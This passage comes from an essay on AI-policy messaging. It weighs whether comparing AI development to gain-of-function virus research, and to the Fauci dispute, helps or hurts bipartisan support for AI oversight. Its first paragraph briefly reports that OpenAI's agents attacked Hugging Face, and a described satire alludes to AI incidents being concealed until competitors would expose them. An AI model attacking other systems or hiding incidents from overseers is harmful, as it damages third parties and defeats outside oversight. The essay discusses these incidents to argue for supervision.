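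Some Republicans already say that Democrats are using AI for political gain. Mike Johnson hinted that the alarm in September had more to do with the approaching election than with AI, and David Sacks has pointed out that some of the people giving warnings are former Biden officials. Democrats have given them some grounds for this complaint. Casar, for example, accused Trump of being "too busy cashing in" on AI, according to Common Dreams. But OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, regardless of the election, and most of the bills have sponsors from both parties. If Republicans began calling AI developers the new Faucis, Democrats could accuse them of using AI for political gain, and would have better evidence for it.

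### Why scientists would feel accused

For scientists, the comparison is also about their jobs. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* describes how, in 2025, members of the Trump administration blamed American science for the pandemic and treated even the lack of proof for a lab leak as a sign that the NIH had become too big. That April, the White House turned COVID.gov, where people used to order tests, into a page accusing Fauci and the NIH of funding the creation of the virus. A researcher who lost a grant in those months won't hear "gain-of-function" as a neutral term for risky work.

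Many virologists accept oversight but object to the accusation that their research may have caused a pandemic. In Michigan Medicine's *Virologists call for rational discourse on gain of function research*, Michael Imperiale, who sat on the federal board that reviewed the bird flu papers, said that research on dangerous pathogens requires oversight but warned against restricting it too much. When NIH leaders suggested that research meant to prepare for pandemics might have caused one, Inside Medicine's *A rebuttal to NIH leadership's screed* answered that vaccines were ready within a year because of earlier NIH-funded work on related coronaviruses.

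Advocates for AI rules need some of these people. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wrote in *Science* that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not", as Common Dreams quotes them. Their argument about AI starts from biology without relying on the dispute over Wuhan, and it evidently interests progressive readers.

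W. Ian Lipkin, a Columbia University epidemiologist, and Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people perceive risk, defended gain-of-function research in the Baltimore Sun on August 16, 2026. Simon Wain-Hobson quotes much of their article to attack it. They argue that knowing which genetic changes make microbes more or less virulent is essential for detecting, preventing and treating diseases that could become pandemics. They say that scientists proposing such studies must already show great benefits and submit their safety plans to rigorous review. They fear that the new federal policy will close laboratories for good, because staff scatter and specimens die.

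Wain-Hobson replies that Lipkin and Fischhoff have confused gain-of-function research in general with the dangerous kind, and that the policy bans only the dangerous kind. He is right about what the policy says, but their fear has some basis. An institution that fails to report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years, so a cautious university may avoid permitted experiments that resemble banned ones.

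They also argue, less convincingly, that researchers have a strong personal incentive to get safety right because they are the ones in the laboratory. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills the researcher and a million other people. The researcher's own expected loss is 0.0001 deaths, and everyone else's is 100. Self-interest will make her careful, but her own risk is only about a millionth of the expected harm.

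An AI executive could use the same defence, since a catastrophe would kill him too. A Democrat who finds it convincing in Lipkin and Fischhoff's article will have trouble rejecting it when it comes from OpenAI. The comparison could therefore do harm even among people who take it seriously.

Virologist Angela Rasmussen reversed the comparison in an October 2026 satire that retells the year's AI incidents as if they had happened in virus laboratories. One laboratory's virus infects a competitor, then escapes again and infects the government of Australia. The laboratory admits to an earlier leak only because its competitors were about to report it. An imaginary member of the public keeps asking whether somebody should step in. Readers who trust virologists can laugh at this and conclude that AI companies need outside supervision. Conservatives who think virologists caused a pandemic and went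 unpunished would reject the satire's premise that virologists are the responsible ones.

### Critics of virology on the left

The left isn't united behind Fauci or the virologists. The COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023 ordered the director of national intelligence to declassify information on possible links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the pandemic. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on March 1, the House passed it 419 to 0 on March 10, and President Biden signed it ten days later.

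Voting for that law didn't mean accusing Fauci of anything, because it only required the disclosure of documents. The vote shows that Democrats will support disclosure about Wuhan, but not that they would support the broader case against virologists. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a law that makes companies hand over their records of serious incidents. Borelli also asks for this, and supporting it doesn't require blaming anyone.

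In 2024 the Biden administration cut off EcoHealth Alliance's federal funding, citing poor transparency and failures of oversight at the Wuhan institute, according to Reason's *Should We Blame Fauci for the COVID Pandemic?* Left-wing magazines have been critical too. The Nation's *Fauci's Truths and Half-Truths About Gain-of-Function Research* judged Fauci's testimony "not literally false" and pointed out that such research has a potential military use. Current Affairs' *How Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Start?* (2022) is a long, friendly interview with Chan.

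After Fauci refused to testify, Neil Harrison and the economist Jeffrey Sachs called for an inquiry with subpoena power, independent of the agencies whose conduct is in question. But in *Open the Files* (2026), they also defended his right to stay silent and said that only someone who misunderstands the Constitution would treat his silence as proof of guilt. Their argument that institutions shouldn't investigate themselves applies almost word for word to AI companies.

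But these are the views of writers, which are a poor guide to what voters think. An advocate who reads The Nation could easily overestimate how many Democrats agree with it.

### Leaving out the names

The simplest remedy is to name neither a culprit nor a hero. This removes the cue that caused the harm in Nicholson's experiments, and it lets Democrats think about AI without first deciding whether Fauci lied.

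The journalist David Wallace-Wells has tried something like this for the virus. He asks readers to imagine that Trump had never been president and that nobody had ever said "bioweapon", and then asks how likely a laboratory accident would have to be to justify a public conversation about whether the research is safe. It would be strange to insist on proof beyond any doubt. An advocate could likewise ask how likely an AI catastrophe would have to be before someone outside an AI company should check its work.

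Taking out the names may not be enough. YouGov's question named nobody, and most Democrats still opposed the restrictions. Some of them probably recognized Trump's agenda, but the phrase "gain of function" may by now be a partisan cue itself. It's also confusing, because its official definition has changed six times in thirteen years, according to the physician Céline Gounder in *Fauci hearing fact-check*. "Experiments that make viruses more dangerous" is clearer and less partisan.

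Leaving Fauci out makes the message less recognizable to Republicans, because more of them have an opinion of him than know about the research. Without him, many of them will have nothing to be angry about. The message also loses the complaint about concealment, which needs someone to accuse of a cover-up. But it keeps the complaints about accidents and self-regulation, which fit AI best, so the argument is only slightly weaker.

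### Ferrets instead of Wuhan

Advocates could compare AI development to the 2011 bird flu experiments on ferrets, which didn't cause a pandemic. Nobody disputes that the experiments happened or what they produced. The people who objected were mostly scientists. One of them, Marc Lipsitch, was still citing the case in May 2026, when he told the online magazine Persuasion that the knowledge could reach someone who wanted to make a virus for bioterrorism. Using this example avoids the dispute over COVID-19's origin, the role of China and most of the anger about lockdowns.

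The case also suggests that outside reviewers of an AI experiment could ask whether a weaker model or a better-sealed test would answer the same question. Wain-Hobson says that Fouchier and Kawaoka could have shown that bird flu can adapt to mammals by selecting a harmless strain that spreads, but that they deliberately chose a harmful one. The government's later review criteria, as Evans and Muldoon (2021) describe them, allowed a project to go ahead only if no equally effective method posed less risk. Democrats and Republicans could both support that rule.

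But Fauci is also part of this story. He defended the work in the Washington Post in 2011. Gounder records that at the July hearing, Paul brought up the ferret experiments and told Fauci he had funded them. An advocate can leave Fauci out, but any conservative host who knows the subject can ask about him.

The ferret story also lacks victims, and the politics of the 2010s suggest that this matters. According to Evans and Muldoon, the subject had "largely" gone quiet by the time the government settled on its review policy. In *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*, Kelle and Dando (2026) distinguish between treating a danger as a diffuse risk to manage and as an immediate threat. They argue that the bird flu dispute stayed in the first category and left scientists largely governing themselves. The dispute over COVID-19's origin moved the subject into the second, which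 brought in the president and Congress and led to restrictions with legal force.

This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants a calm, nonpartisan version of the comparison. The calm version existed for nearly ten years and led only to a committee. Kelle and Dando can't rule out that politicians acted because of the deaths rather than the accusations, but in either case the ferret experiments alone hadn't been enough to make them act.

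### Chan's "either way" argument

Chan thinks COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory, but her August essay argues for an outside regulator either way. She writes that the hazards in laboratories remain even if the virus came from an animal market, and that if it came from a laboratory, "we already know the price." She expects a catastrophic leak this century unless someone brings the research under real supervision.

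Most of her evidence has nothing to do with Wuhan in 2019. A 2024 review counted about 300 laboratory workers who were infected between 2000 and 2021 by the germs they were studying. Reporting is voluntary, so the true number is probably higher. At least 53 laboratories in 22 countries now operate at the highest level of containment. At Fort Detrick in Maryland, a major center for research on deadly germs, a worker found a large hole in a protective suit. Investigators concluded that someone had made it on purpose but never found out who. They also found other serious safety violations, and the laboratory closed for almost six months.

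She wants an independent regulator modeled partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with one national standard for all research regardless of who pays for it. The regulator could stop experiments, investigate accidents and move the riskiest work away from cities, according to The Defender. She calls Paul's Risky Research Review Act a starting point but says it is too narrow because it covers only federally funded research.

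This is the most useful version of the comparison for AI. The weakness in Tegmark's argument was that the United States has never imposed on private virology the rules he wants to impose on AI companies. If Congress did what Chan asks, that precedent would exist. Until then, an advocate can ask for the same rule in both fields without pretending that virology already has it.

The "either way" step removes the need to agree about Wuhan, and someone who strongly favors the market explanation has already taken it. In *Forget about COVID-19's origins*, Neil Vora (2026), a physician who spent nearly a decade investigating epidemics for the CDC, still calls for both stricter laboratory standards and a crackdown on the wildlife trade, since whichever of the two didn't cause the last pandemic could cause the next. He wants research funders and journals to enforce the laboratory standards, which is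 milder than having a regulator do it. He also complains that animal importers may vouch for the health of their own animals. Democrats could easily apply that complaint to AI companies, because it is about self-regulation and doesn't involve scientists.

Chan's essay is less neutral than its main argument. She calls a laboratory escape probable and singles out Fauci and Francis Collins for defending the bird flu work. When she made the case for a leak in the Times in 2024, Science-Based Medicine's *The New York Times promotes lab leak conspiracy theories* called her the "queen" of such theories. That was unfair, since several intelligence agencies lean the same way, but an advocate still has to work with her reputation. Readers who would never finish an article by Chan might agree with everything Vora writes about laboratories in his.

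Conservatives lose more from this version than from the others. They have to give up the satisfaction of being right about Wuhan and accept a powerful new federal agency with authority over private companies. The conservatives in Engagious' focus groups distrusted bureaucracy, so an advocate speaking to people like them should use Chan's reasoning without mentioning the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

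### Speakers from both parties

The last remedy is for a Republican and a Democrat to make the comparison together, so that neither party's voters can easily dismiss it as the other side's idea. Paul and Gary Peters have shown that this can work in virology with their Risky Research Review Act. *Preparing Now for the Next Deadly Pandemic* (Moffit and Redfield, 2026), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation in July 2026, credits both men for the act. Robert Redfield ran the CDC during Trump's first term.

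A week later the two senators split over whether to hold Fauci in contempt, which is about the best real-world evidence for making the comparison without naming a culprit.

Nicholson's results suggest that pairing a Republican senator with a Democratic one would mostly prevent losses. If people recoil from the other party's leaders and don't much follow their own, adding a Democrat to a Republican's message will make Democrats less hostile to it without inspiring them to support it. The pairing would also lose some of the comparison's appeal to the right. Conservatives like the story partly because in it outsiders were right and the establishment was wrong, and two senators from opposite parties agreeing with each other look a lot like the establishment.

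Hawley and Richard Blumenthal are the obvious pair for AI, but they already have a bill and an argument about Big Tech that works, and comparing AI to virus research could only strain their partnership. Vora and Chan would be a more interesting choice. They disagree about where COVID-19 came from but agree that laboratories need stricter rules, so their names on a joint article would be enough to show that people can support such rules whichever origin they believe. Neither is known to have compared AI development to virus research, and they might not want to.

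Paul and Peters would be the most persuasive choice if Paul decided he understood AI well enough to regulate it. They don't have long, because Peters leaves the Senate in January.
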